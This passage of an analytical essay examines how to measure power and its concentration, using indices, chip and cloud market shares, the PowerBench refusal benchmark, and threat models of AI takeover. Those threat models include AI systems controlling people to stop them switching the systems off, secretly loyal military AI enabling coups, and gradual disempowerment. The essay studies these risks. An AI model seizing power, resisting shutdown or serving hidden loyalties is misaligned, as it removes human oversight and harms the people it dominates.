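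We can compare two agents' power to bring about a specific outcome even when neither is close to having absolute power. For example, we can ask whether the firm or the army is better able to close the ports, even if one of them would rather run the schools.

### Resistance and power over others

These measures treat other people's behaviour as part of the agent's circumstances. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would accept whatever any one of them suggested. In his sense, each has absolute power over the toppings. That power, like the postman's power to rule the country if everybody obeyed him, would disappear as soon as the others cared enough to object.

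To measure power in Weber's sense, we have to recalculate the scores with other people resisting. Suppose the minister would normally let Dana have any of job X's four posts, but could keep her from the ports and the hospitals. If he did, her POWER in job X would fall from 4/5 to 2/3 and her empowerment from 2 bits to 1, the same as in job Y without opposition. If nobody could keep her from Y's two posts, X would give her more power than Y only while the minister did not oppose her.

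Heitzig and Potham partly do this by averaging over the goals that other people might have. But an average can hide the case that matters most. The firm's two plans each have a 90% chance of success, so an average would not distinguish them, even though only one could work if the soldiers came out.

None of the three measures directly captures power over other people. Running the army and running the schools each count as one end state, although a general can make far more people do what he wants. One remedy is to measure how much an agent can change somebody else's score. Turner and his co-authors cite experiments with computer games in which a character that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved as an adversary, while one that maximised it was helpful. By the same method, the minister, who can block two of Dana's posts, can reduce her empowerment by 1 bit.

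This remedy misses threats. If the minister threatens to dismiss Dana's brother for taking the ports, she can still reach all four posts, so her empowerment remains 2 bits. But the threat might make her almost certain to refuse the ports, which would give the minister a great deal of power over her on Dahl's measure. Her POWER would fall if we included her brother's dismissal in the outcomes she values, but we would have to think of including it.

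It can also miss domination. Pettit's slave with the kindly master can reach as many end states as a free man, so he has the same POWER and empowerment. Heitzig and Potham come closer to Pettit's view because, when they predict what a person will do, they assume she expects the AI system to take the worst action it has not committed itself to avoiding. A system that keeps harmful options open therefore makes her act more cautiously and may lower her power, even if it never uses them. But they don't extend this assumption to other people who might have power over her.

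A rise in one agent's score also doesn't mean that anyone else's has fallen. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents. Tarsney expects agents who want different things and won't defer to one another to be at least partly rivals for power, but he leaves the conditions for others to work out. If the firm's POWER doubled next year, we would still have to calculate what the citizens could achieve before and after, both with the firm's help and against its opposition.

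## Measuring how concentrated power is

Even an exact measure of the firm's power would not show how concentrated power is in the imaginary country, because that depends on how much everyone else has. A claim that power is concentrated has to specify four things:

- **Whose power it is.** The holders might be people, companies or countries. If ten firms each own a tenth of the chips, ownership looks dispersed until we learn that one family owns nine of the firms.
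- **Which outcomes it covers.** The dockers may have most of the power to close the ports and almost none over what the schools teach.
- **Which kind of power it is.** A few people may have most of the power to get things done without having much power over others. A share of the country's money or chips is not yet a share of either.
- **Whom we are comparing.** A firm that runs 90% of the AI agents used by businesses may run only 5% of all agents once we include those that citizens use.

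Concentration also differs from inequality, which means only that people hold different amounts. If two companies each own half the country's chips, they are equal, but together they own all the chips. If half of ten million citizens had two votes each and the rest had one, the citizens would be unequal, but nobody would have more than a tiny fraction of the votes. Concentration is also different from the total amount of power. An electricity shortage that halved what every company could do would leave each company's share unchanged.

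### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one holder has everything, H is 1. If n holders have equal shares, H is 1/n, so five equal holders give an H of 0.2. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for more. A company with half the market adds 0.25 to H, while ten companies with 5% each add 0.025 in total.

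H depends on both the number of holders and how unequal their shares are. With n holders, it equals 1/n plus n times the variance of their shares. Two companies with 50% each score 0.5, entirely because there are only two of them. Four companies with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.52, of which 0.25 comes from their number and 0.27 from their unequal shares. The two markets get almost the same score, although only one has a dominant company.

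Including people who hold nothing doesn't change H. For example, H for the country's chips is the same whether we count only the companies or add ten million citizens who own none.

### One seat in parliament

We can use the same formula for power itself if we can work out each agent's share of it. Shares are easiest to work out in voting. Suppose the country's parliament has 100 seats and a bill needs 51 votes. The Harbour Party has 50 seats, the Farmers' Party has 49, and an independent has one. Each party's members always vote together.

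The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a member's vote is decisive. We list every combination of votes that would pass a bill, and ask who could defeat the bill by switching sides:

| Who votes for the bill | Votes | Who could defeat it by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour and Farmers | 99 | Harbour, Farmers |
| Harbour and the independent | 51 | Harbour, the independent |
| All three | 100 | Harbour |

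Harbour is decisive three times, and the Farmers and the independent once each, so Harbour has 60% of the power and the other two have 20% each. The Farmers have 49 times as many seats as the independent but no more power, because either can give Harbour the votes it lacks, and even together they can't pass anything without Harbour.

Suppose Harbour wins one seat from the Farmers in a by-election. With 51 seats, it can pass or block any bill alone, so it has 100% of the power. The Herfindahl index of seats barely changes, but the index of power more than doubles. The table also shows two alternative changes.

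| Seats: Harbour, Farmers, independent | Shares of power | H of seats | H of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 (before the by-election) | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.4902 | 0.44 |
| 51, 48, 1 (Harbour gains one seat) | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.4906 | 1 |
| 49, 49, 2 (independent gains one from Harbour) | 33% each | 0.4806 | 0.33 |
| 50, 25, 25 (independent gains 24 from Farmers) | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.3750 | 0.44 |

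A researcher who committed the vehicle fallacy by treating seats as power would find almost no change in concentration after Harbour's takeover. They would also report a large fall when 24 seats moved from the Farmers to the independent, although that changed nobody's power.

### Where chips differ from votes

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but in practice some members usually vote together. If Harbour and the independent had a firm pact, they already controlled parliament before the by-election. The index also assumes that everyone obeys the result of a vote, but an army willing to close parliament could do so without holding any seats.

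AI chips have no equivalent of the 51-vote rule. Owning 51% of a country's chips doesn't entitle a company to decide what happens to the other 49%, and a company that goes from 50% to 51% can do only slightly more computing.

There may still be thresholds. Suppose that training the next generation of agents takes 51,000 chips, and three companies have 50,000, 49,000 and 1,000. If the largest company bought 1,000 chips from the second largest, it could train the new agents without help, and its rivals could not, even if they joined forces. This is like Harbour's by-election, except that the rivals could order more chips and reach the threshold too, whereas two opposing parties can't both have 51 of 100 seats. It is also much harder to know in advance where such a threshold lies than to look up a parliament's rules.

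Companies in the AI supply chain have something close to a veto. If producing AI agents takes a chip designer, a manufacturer and a data-centre company, and none of them can be replaced, each can stop production however small its revenue. On the Banzhaf index, each would have a third of the power. But this is only the power to stop production, and it would not let the manufacturer decide what the agents do.

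### Shares of AI chips

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on whether we measure it by value or by computing power. Stead and Hobbs cite its share by value, which is 83%. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that Nvidia has a little over 60% of computing power and that Google and Amazon account for most of the rest. H for chip designers is therefore about 0.7 by value but 0.4 to 0.5 by computing power.

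Prices probably explain part of the gap. Nvidia sells its chips at a profit, while Google has mostly kept its chips, called TPUs, for its own use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks the industry, values a TPU at what Google pays its suppliers. To compare computing power, Epoch converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch warns that real performance can differ from these specifications.

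Manufacturing seems more concentrated than design. According to Stead and Hobbs, TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, produces around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. That would give an H of at least 0.81, although the figure depends on which chips count as the most advanced.

Ownership of the finished chips is more dispersed. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the largest share, around 25% of all computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If Google has a quarter and the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the five contribute about 0.12 to H, or more if the four have unequal shares.

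These estimates are hard to reconcile with Stead and Hobbs's statement that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of AI computing, which would leave less than 5% for Meta and Oracle together. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's main AI lab alone was using the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025. The world total was around 20 million by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta rents some of its computing, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the five-company estimate is safer to use because Epoch publishes its data and methods.

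### Owners, users and customers

Many of the companies that use AI chips don't own them. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
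| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Among these five alone, H is 0.22, close to the 0.20 that five equal users would give. A worldwide index would also include other users. Even if the five had used half of the world's AI computing power, they would have contributed only 0.22 × 0.5² = 0.055 to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out. That is the right method for finding out who could cut off a developer's computing. To find out who decides which models to train, we should count chips by user instead, at least while the users' contracts last.

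A developer's share of the world's computing power can also change much less than what it can do. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* reports that the world total grew 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the total would have grown about 11-fold over those two years, and OpenAI's share would have risen by only about half. A measure of concentration would reflect the rise in share, but the 17-fold growth better indicates how much more OpenAI could do.

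Nvidia's large share doesn't mean that it can dictate terms to its customers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, so losing one of them would cost it, on average, at least a tenth of that revenue. Those customers also depend on Nvidia to different degrees. About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own TPUs, while the other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. If Nvidia raised its prices, Google would be better placed than those companies, even if Google owned no more computing power than they did.

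None of these shares include the US government, though its export controls restrict which chips Nvidia can sell to China. An index of chip ownership gives no weight to an actor that owns few chips but can block their sale.

### Shares of the cloud market

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that put Amazon's share of the market at 26%, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16% in the third quarter of 2026. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds smaller shares from the same research: 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba, 3% for SpaceX, and 2% each for Anthropic and CoreWeave. Together these shares give an H of about 0.13, between the values for seven and eight equal companies.

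A year earlier, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 29%, 20% and 13% of the market, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their contribution to H has since fallen from 0.141 to 0.129, mainly because Amazon lost share to Google. But the market grew so fast that Amazon's cloud revenue still rose by 39%.

These figures are only a rough guide to AI, which accounts for about a third of the market. They also count Anthropic as a separate provider, although it rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google. If either could put Anthropic out of business by ending its contract, the power to keep cloud services running would be more concentrated than the market shares suggest.

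### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, would measure power relations between actors (power-over) rather than their shares of a resource. It starts with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. It would describe each group's power over each of the others by its bases, means, scope and degree. All four dimensions come from Dahl, who called degree the "amount" of power.

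The index would also record what one actor loses by exerting influence and what the other loses by complying. In the imaginary country, the firm's data centres are a base of its power over ministers, and its threat to move them abroad is a means. The scope of that power includes the tax on AI agents. Its degree is 0.6, the amount by which the threat raises the probability that ministers shelve the tax. What the firm loses would depend on whether it had to carry out the threat. A separate entry would cover the ministers' power over the firm.

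This proposal comes closer to measuring power than market share does, because it treats a data centre only as a base of power, which has no effect without some means of using it. The proposal also warns against using one number for an actor's total power, since it is hard to compare having more money with having better ways to use it.

So far the index is only a framework, with no scores. Under the proposal, experts from all four groups would use the Delphi method to choose what to measure. They would answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until the results settled. The aim is not to make everyone's power equal, since governments, for instance, should have more power than companies to make regulations.

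The index would need further work before it could measure concentration. If it treated the technology sector as one actor, it could give the same scores whether the sector had one company or a thousand. The proposal allows for dividing the groups further, but even comparing every pair of actors might miss power that depends on combinations of them. In parliament, for example, the independent's one vote matters only when the two parties disagree, so we can't work out her power by comparing her with each party separately.

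### Adding up everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase people's power in general, so they need a way to combine the power of many individuals. In their "Fair Objective" paper, they begin with each person's power in bits and derive a formula from axioms that the total should satisfy. The total must depend only on how much power people have, not on who they are, and it must rise whenever anyone's power rises. People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. Three more axioms concern how power is distributed:

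- **Inequality aversion.** Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, provided that it doesn't reverse their order.
- **Limited trade-off.** Some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.
- **Disempowerment focus.** Adding an all-powerful person doesn't change the total.

With two technical axioms, about delays and about combining unconnected situations, these lead to the formula:

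P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

W is one person's power, Σ adds up the results for everyone, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the formula gives the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 4 bits each, so each can choose among 16 goals. The sum is 2 × 1/16 = 1/8, and P is 3 bits. If one had 7 bits and the other had 1, their total would still be 8 bits, but P would be only about 1 bit.

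A higher ξ gives the weakest more protection. Suppose everyone has 1 bit and one person loses it. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person could make up for the loss, and with ξ at 10, the same is true of gains to 1,023 other people.

This makes sense for an AI system that is supposed to avoid disempowering anyone, but P doesn't measure concentration. If a third person with 30 bits, enough to choose among a billion goals, joined the two people with 4 bits each, P would stay almost exactly 3. A society with an overlord would score the same as one without, as long as everyone else could achieve as much as before. P would fall if the overlord took away their options, but not if he merely could do so and everyone expected him not to. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not study people's ability to affect one another's power.

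An extra person with ordinary power, by contrast, lowers the score. If the newcomer had 4 bits like the other two, P would fall from 3 to 2.4, so we can't use P to compare countries of different sizes. P also leaves out the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham note that a system doing research for people might gain more power from the research than they do, if it understood findings that they could not. Because P is calculated from each individual's power, it may miss what people like the dockers can do only together. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could measure the power of groups as well.

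### PowerBench

AI may also shift power through the everyday advice it gives. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models refuse requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. It defines power as a person's capacity to obtain the outcomes they want, and distinguishes three types of request. In *self-empowerment*, the user gains power without taking it from anyone. In *disempowerment*, someone else loses power but the user gains none. In *power grabbing*, the user takes power from someone else.

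Martorell and colleagues' main dataset has 576 such requests, set in contexts such as workplaces, markets and governments. None specifies the user's method, so a model can't be refusing because of it. Another 192 requests, used as controls, shift no power but raise other issues that often lead models to refuse. They sent all the requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, and had another model judge which answers were refusals.

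| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabbing more often than disempowerment, and disempowerment more often than self-empowerment. The refusal rate for power grabbing rose from 13.8% when one individual would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models.

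Martorell and colleagues also varied the identity of the user and the nationalities of both the user and the person or group affected. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three types. Models from both countries refused less often when asked to help others take power from the United States than when asked to help American users take power from others, but the differences were small. In scenarios that set the United States and its allies against China and its allies, swapping sides changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

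The models answered each request once, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a persistent user might get more help than these rates suggest. The rates also don't measure gains in power, since the advice may not work and someone whom one model refuses can try another. Martorell and colleagues say they measured bias in refusals, not its effect on the distribution of power.

Even if all the advice worked, we could not tell from these rates whether power was becoming more concentrated. Suppose Harbour and the independent each ask a model how to win one more seat. Both requests are power grabs. If Harbour takes a seat from the Farmers, the Herfindahl index of power rises from 0.44 to 1, but if the independent takes one from Harbour, the index falls to 0.33.

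PowerBench specifies whether each user is a newcomer, established or already dominant. With all three types pooled, the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step up, though Martorell and colleagues detected no clear effect within any single type. Models may therefore be slightly less likely to help those who already have the most power. Whether that reduces concentration would depend on how often the powerful ask for help and how much more than others they can do with the answer.

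## The concentration argument, premise by premise

Each step in the argument that AI will concentrate power is plausible on some notion of power, but not on the same one throughout.

| Step | What "power" has to mean |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems come to do most of the work that now needs people | The systems' general ability, plus the opportunity to use it |
| 2. A few people control those systems | Being able to steer them, which owning them does not guarantee |
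| 3. Those few can get done alone what used to take very many | Power-to |
| 4. Everyone else loses the leverage of being needed | The power that the many had over the few |
| 5. The few hold power over everyone else | Power-over |
| 6. The few can keep their power | Power to prevail against resistance, year after year |

The evidence for step 1 comes mostly from tests of general ability. A system that schedules ships well in a test will not run a port until the port authority connects it to the cranes, so a forecaster also has to predict what employers, officials and generals will let AI systems do. Armies, for example, are often slow to buy new technology. Rose Hadshar, in her interview with 80,000 Hours, finds this more worrying than reassuring, because she fears that armies will adopt AI slowly at first and then very suddenly, without having got used to vetting it properly.

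Step 3 combines two claims, that the few need nobody else's labour and that they need nobody else's consent. Automation directly supports the first, but it supports the second only where people used to give or withhold consent by agreeing or refusing to work. Suppose the firm in the imaginary country wants to build a dam that will flood a village. Machines can replace builders who might have refused the job, but they don't remove the planning court or the villagers' right to sue.

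### From "the few gain" to "the many lose"

Hadshar moves from one notion of power to the other when she summarizes her argument. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post announcing her profile, she describes the risk as a small group amassing "unchecked power over everyone else". Her first reason for expecting this is that automation could concentrate "the power to get stuff done".

The 80,000 Hours profile offers three mechanisms for the missing step, and the conclusion follows only if at least one of them holds. A group might use AI to seize control of a government or company. It might become rich enough to influence existing institutions or bypass them. Or most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and coordinate against it.

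Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 alone either. Suppose a baker's best customer learns to bake her own bread. The baker loses his leverage over her, but she gains no power over him. Suppose instead that she also owns his shop. When she needed his bread, each could hurt the other, but now only she can hurt him. Losing leverage over people makes them independent of you, but it puts you in their power only if you still depend on them or can't resist their force.

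### Bales's three kinds of disempowerment

The fullest analysis of this gap is in Bales, which is about AI systems that take power for themselves. Bales starts from the idea that power has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains it, another is disempowered. He avoids the term "zero-sum" because that would require measuring gains and losses in the same units. Power-to has no dual nature, as the example of the researcher who cures cancer shows, so humans need not lose power just because AI systems gain power-to. Not all power-over has a dual nature either, since Bales agrees that a good basketball coach has power over her players without disempowering them. His considered claim is that domination, which he defines as illegitimate power over someone, always has a dual nature.

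He then distinguishes three ways in which humans might lose power:

- **Domination.** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation.** People lose the power to build a flourishing life, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. These humans are disenfranchised, because they have no say in most of what civilisation does, but they are not incapacitated. He concedes that some would not call this disempowerment.

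Bales thinks that AI systems in control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people even if they never used their power. It is harder to say whether they would use it. They might do so to get people's labour or to stop people from switching them off. Either motive would give a system reason to control people only if its abilities fell within what he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weaker system couldn't control people, while a much stronger one could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. A system might pass through this zone as it improved. It is also possible that no such zone exists, because any system able to control people would already be too strong to need to.

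The argument also requires that controlling people by force work better than trading with them. Force invites retaliation, and people could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled or ally with a rival system. Trade might get an AI system the same labour at less risk. This could still give the system power over people, as critics say trade and lending institutions give rich countries power over poor ones, but showing that would need a further argument.

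Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend mainly on the AI systems' goals. A stock-trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade in the next minute would gain little from controlling the world's farmland. One whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, might take every resource it could. Bales calls such goals "broadly scoped" and considers it an open question whether AI systems will have them. If they do, they could incapacitate people just by taking the resources that people live on. This would not require a Goldilocks zone, since a system can take resources from people who are neither useful nor dangerous to it.

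Bales ends with a list of ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four concern AI systems' goals, such as whether these goals will lead them to seek power. Three concern the systems' means: whether they will be much more capable than humans, whether they will outnumber humans, and whether humans will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. The other three concern the Goldilocks zone, force versus trade, and whether AI systems will gain power-to in ways that deprive others of theirs. Not all ten have to be true. Bales finds the existing arguments for them speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

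### What changes when people hold the AI

The same logical point applies to people who use AI. If a firm gets more done with AI, it doesn't follow that others lose power, just as it wouldn't follow if the firm's software were acting for itself. The claims about AI systems' abilities and numbers also apply here, as part of step 1.

The concentration argument mostly does not need the claims about AI goals, because a chief executive or a president might want power for familiar human reasons. But it does need AI systems to do what the few want, which is close to the opposite of Bales's assumption that humans will lack control over what AI systems pursue. Evidence that AI is hard to control therefore strengthens the case for AI takeover and weakens step 2. The 80,000 Hours profile notes that people might be less willing to attempt a power grab with AI that could turn on them.

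People's ambitions may also be narrower than those of a machine that can never have enough. One commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes by Hadshar, suggests that a coup becomes less attractive as people get closer to having everything they want for themselves. Another replies that factions may still seize power because they fear what their rivals would do with it. Hadshar's profile adds that people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, so average human ambition is a poor guide.

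The Goldilocks zone matters less for people, because some want power over others for its own sake. The profile grants that rulers whose position was completely secure would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, but they might still do it out of spite or fanaticism.

The concentration argument needs a different definition of disenfranchisement from the one Bales uses. Bales applies the word to humanity as a species, so if one man ruled the world, humanity would still be shaping civilisation through him. The concentration argument concerns how much influence most people lose, which depends on how much they had. According to the profile, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. They have less electoral influence to lose than Norwegians do, though they may still have influence because their rulers need their work.

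### Repairing the argument

One repair is to show that the few and the many compete for the same resources. Suppose the imaginary country generates 100 units of electricity, of which the firm uses 20 and everyone else uses 80. The firm's agents then become so profitable that it can outbid the rest for 60 units. If the supply stays at 100, everyone else is left with 40, but if the firm's demand leads to new power stations that raise the supply to 140, everyone else still has 80. Bales makes the same point about mining, where a new technology may leave everyone with more metal, but a miner who takes the easily reached ore leaves less for others. The repair therefore works only for things whose supply can't keep up with demand, perhaps including land near the capital or the attention of ministers. People lose power-to in this way, but a shortage of electricity does not by itself put them under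 the firm's control.

Another repair is to show that the few will use their power-to in order to gain power-over. The firm might buy the only water company, finance a party or build armed machines. This repair requires evidence of motive and opportunity. Of the two motives that Bales gives to AI systems, the firm might share the wish to stop people from interfering. It would have little use for redundant people's labour, because it already has a million agents.

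The last way to repair the argument is to appeal to people's loss of leverage, which requires neither a shortage nor a motive. Hadshar points out in the interview that labour is valuable and that nobody can seize it, although a government can lock up the person who has it. Automation can still make that labour worthless. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike could cost it up to 60% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay nearly all the taxes and wages bring in only 5%, the same strike would cost it at most 5%. Soldiers and officials lose leverage in the same way when the government no longer needs them to carry out its orders.

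This loss may not be steady. Hadshar thinks manual work could become more valuable for a time if AI replaces office workers before robots can do physical jobs. People could use that period to bargain for protections that do not depend on their work.

With the gaps filled, the argument runs:

1. The few can run the economy and the army without the many.
2. The many can no longer impose a serious cost on the few by refusing to work or obey.
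3. The many still depend on the few for things they need, or can't resist their force.
4. Nobody else can reliably stop the few from exploiting this.
5. So the few have unchecked power over the many.

Here the argument moves explicitly from power-to to power-over. The first premise supports the second, but the third and fourth need separate evidence. The third would be false of a community with its own land, machines and defences, which could live without the few. The fourth would be false if courts could still enforce their orders, or if a rival of equal strength would intervene. The conclusion is about what the few could do, so it may hold even if they treat everyone well.

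### AI-enabled coups

Soldiers' loss of leverage is central to the best-developed account of how a small group might take over a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three dangers:

- AI systems in the army and government could be loyal to one leader personally.
- They could have secret loyalties that others fail to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

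In its summary, *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters, and says that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) divides the possible routes into military coups, "self-built hard power" and autocratisation. These routes rely on different parts of the repaired argument.

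In a military coup, someone takes control of an existing army. If machines had replaced the soldiers, citizens would lose the protection of soldiers who might refuse orders, even if nobody's power to get things done had increased. This could happen while the rest of the economy still relied on human workers, so citizens might keep some leverage after the coup. A ruler with an automated army could clear protesters from every square in the country, but a dockworkers' strike could still close the ports.

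Self-built hard power means a private group builds its own armed forces. This is the clearest case of gaining power-over through power-to, and it requires the group to be far ahead of everyone else. Hadshar thinks a company could build a robot army quickly and secretly only after a very large intelligence explosion, a rapid series of advances set off by AI systems that improve AI.

In autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his office. He already has legal powers, but officials might refuse his unlawful orders. He doesn't need a lead over other users of AI. As Hadshar observes, several competing companies could all supply the government with systems that obey him personally.

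The routes therefore call for different remedies. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If three companies each supplied a third of the army's drones, a chief executive whose company's drones were secretly loyal to him would control only that third. Using several providers would not help if all three companies had built their drones to obey the president. The report also distinguishes concentration *between* AI projects from concentration *within* them. If three people ran each of five rival companies without needing their staff, fifteen people would control the whole industry, even though it might look dispersed.

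A successful plotter might not keep this power. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make it easier for misaligned AI systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust those systems and could not easily use other people to control them. In that case, the second step of the original argument, that a few people control the systems, might stop being true soon after the coup.

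### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose power without anyone planning it. Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and their co-authors described this possibility in 2025 as *gradual disempowerment*. As the 80,000 Hours interview describes it, people contribute less and less to the economy, AI increasingly shapes what they know, and power passes to AI systems, perhaps very many of them.

Imagine a company lets AI systems choose its suppliers because its competitors already do. Newspapers and ministries then hand over more of their decisions for similar reasons. After twenty years, thousands of systems adjust prices, news and regulations in response to one another, and ministers can no longer change the tax system without causing unpredictable failures.

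This story needs only one of the three repairs, the loss of leverage. Nobody has to seize anything or want to rule. But the story doesn't reach the concentration argument's conclusion, because the ministers have lost the power to change taxes and perhaps nobody has gained it. Bales showed that one party can gain power-to without another losing it, but people can also lose power-to without anyone gaining it.

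Hadshar therefore separates power *concentration*, in which a small number of actors hold most of the power, from a power *shift*, in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human. She doesn't know which is more likely. A measure of concentration could miss a shift. If a million AI systems each held a millionth of all power, the Herfindahl index would be 0.000001, as low as in a very equal democracy. But if the systems were copies that always acted together, we might count them as one holder, and the index would be 1.

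Her notes sort the possibilities along two scales. One concerns who holds power, from humans to AI systems, and the other runs from deliberate power-seeking to what she calls emergent dynamics. Speed is separate from both scales. Politicians who follow a ten-year plan to end democracy are seeking power slowly. If competing companies released extremely persuasive AI before anyone had a defence against it, people could lose power within months without anyone intending it.

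Hadshar doesn't consider it very important whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and says she limits her profile to humans for simplicity. The distinction may matter little to someone who has lost all influence, but it affects whether we can call that person dominated. On Pettit's account only agents dominate, so people who lose power are not dominated if nobody in particular can interfere with them at will. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Hadshar notes that checking models for secret loyalties could prevent a coup but would do little about gradual disempowerment.

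### Ammann's alternative: failing checks and balances

Ammann, who works at the research agency ARIA, prefers to describe the danger as the undermining of existing checks and balances. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* gives Hadshar's version of the idea, which she warns may differ from Ammann's. Hadshar lists three kinds of check on the powerful:

- **Formal checks**, such as laws and elections.
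- **Checks on hard power.** Money, military force and the ability to earn are spread widely enough that other powerful actors can resist.
- **Soft checks.** People have access to information, and the truth is often more convincing than lies.

These checks developed among actors with roughly human abilities, and they may no longer work if AI makes some actors much faster and more capable. Hadshar likes this description partly because it shows how losing one check endangers the rest. A court's ruling against the firm is harder to enforce if the firm also controls the police machines, and voters are less likely to object if the firm's assistants tell them the ruling was unimportant.

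The proposal is useful for the repaired argument, whose conclusion is about unchecked power. It draws attention to the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook if we ask only who has the most chips or money. It also covers gradual disempowerment, where checks fail even though no one has attacked them.

But unchecked power is different from concentrated power, and we need to describe both. In a country with a thousand local bosses, each with unchecked power over one valley, power is dispersed but everybody is subject to domination. A central bank may have most of the power to set interest rates, but that concentrated power is checked if a parliament can overrule the bank and courts can review what it does.

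We can't avoid the concept of power by talking about checks, either. A law checks the firm only if somebody can enforce it against the firm's resistance. To find out whether a check still works, we have to ask what would happen if the firm tried to ignore it, and the answer depends on the power of both the firm and the enforcers.

### Would it last?

So far the repaired argument shows at most that the few have unchecked power at one point in time. The original sixth step adds that they can keep it, partly because redundant workers can't regain influence by striking.

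Hadshar gives further reasons why such a regime might outlast earlier ones. Rival states conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single world power would have no rivals. If several powers remained, they might use AI systems to enforce a permanent division of resources between them. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that a government run by AI could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

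These reasons are better evidence for a long-lasting regime than for a permanent one. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5% chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting fifty years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI surveillance and an automated army cut the yearly risk to 1%, that chance rises to about 60%, but the regime still has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For the regime to be permanent, its yearly risk would have to fall towards zero and stay there. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything will last for ever, and thinks extreme concentration would be bad enough if it lasted ten years or a hundred.

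Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a similar standard for permanent human disempowerment. People must lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI is not enough, because people may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it, or institutions that can change the arrangement.

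A forecaster therefore needs to know what people could do both before and after losing power. Once the dockers' skills have died out, the people might be able to remove the few from office but still depend on the few's machines.

### Do threat models need a definition of power?

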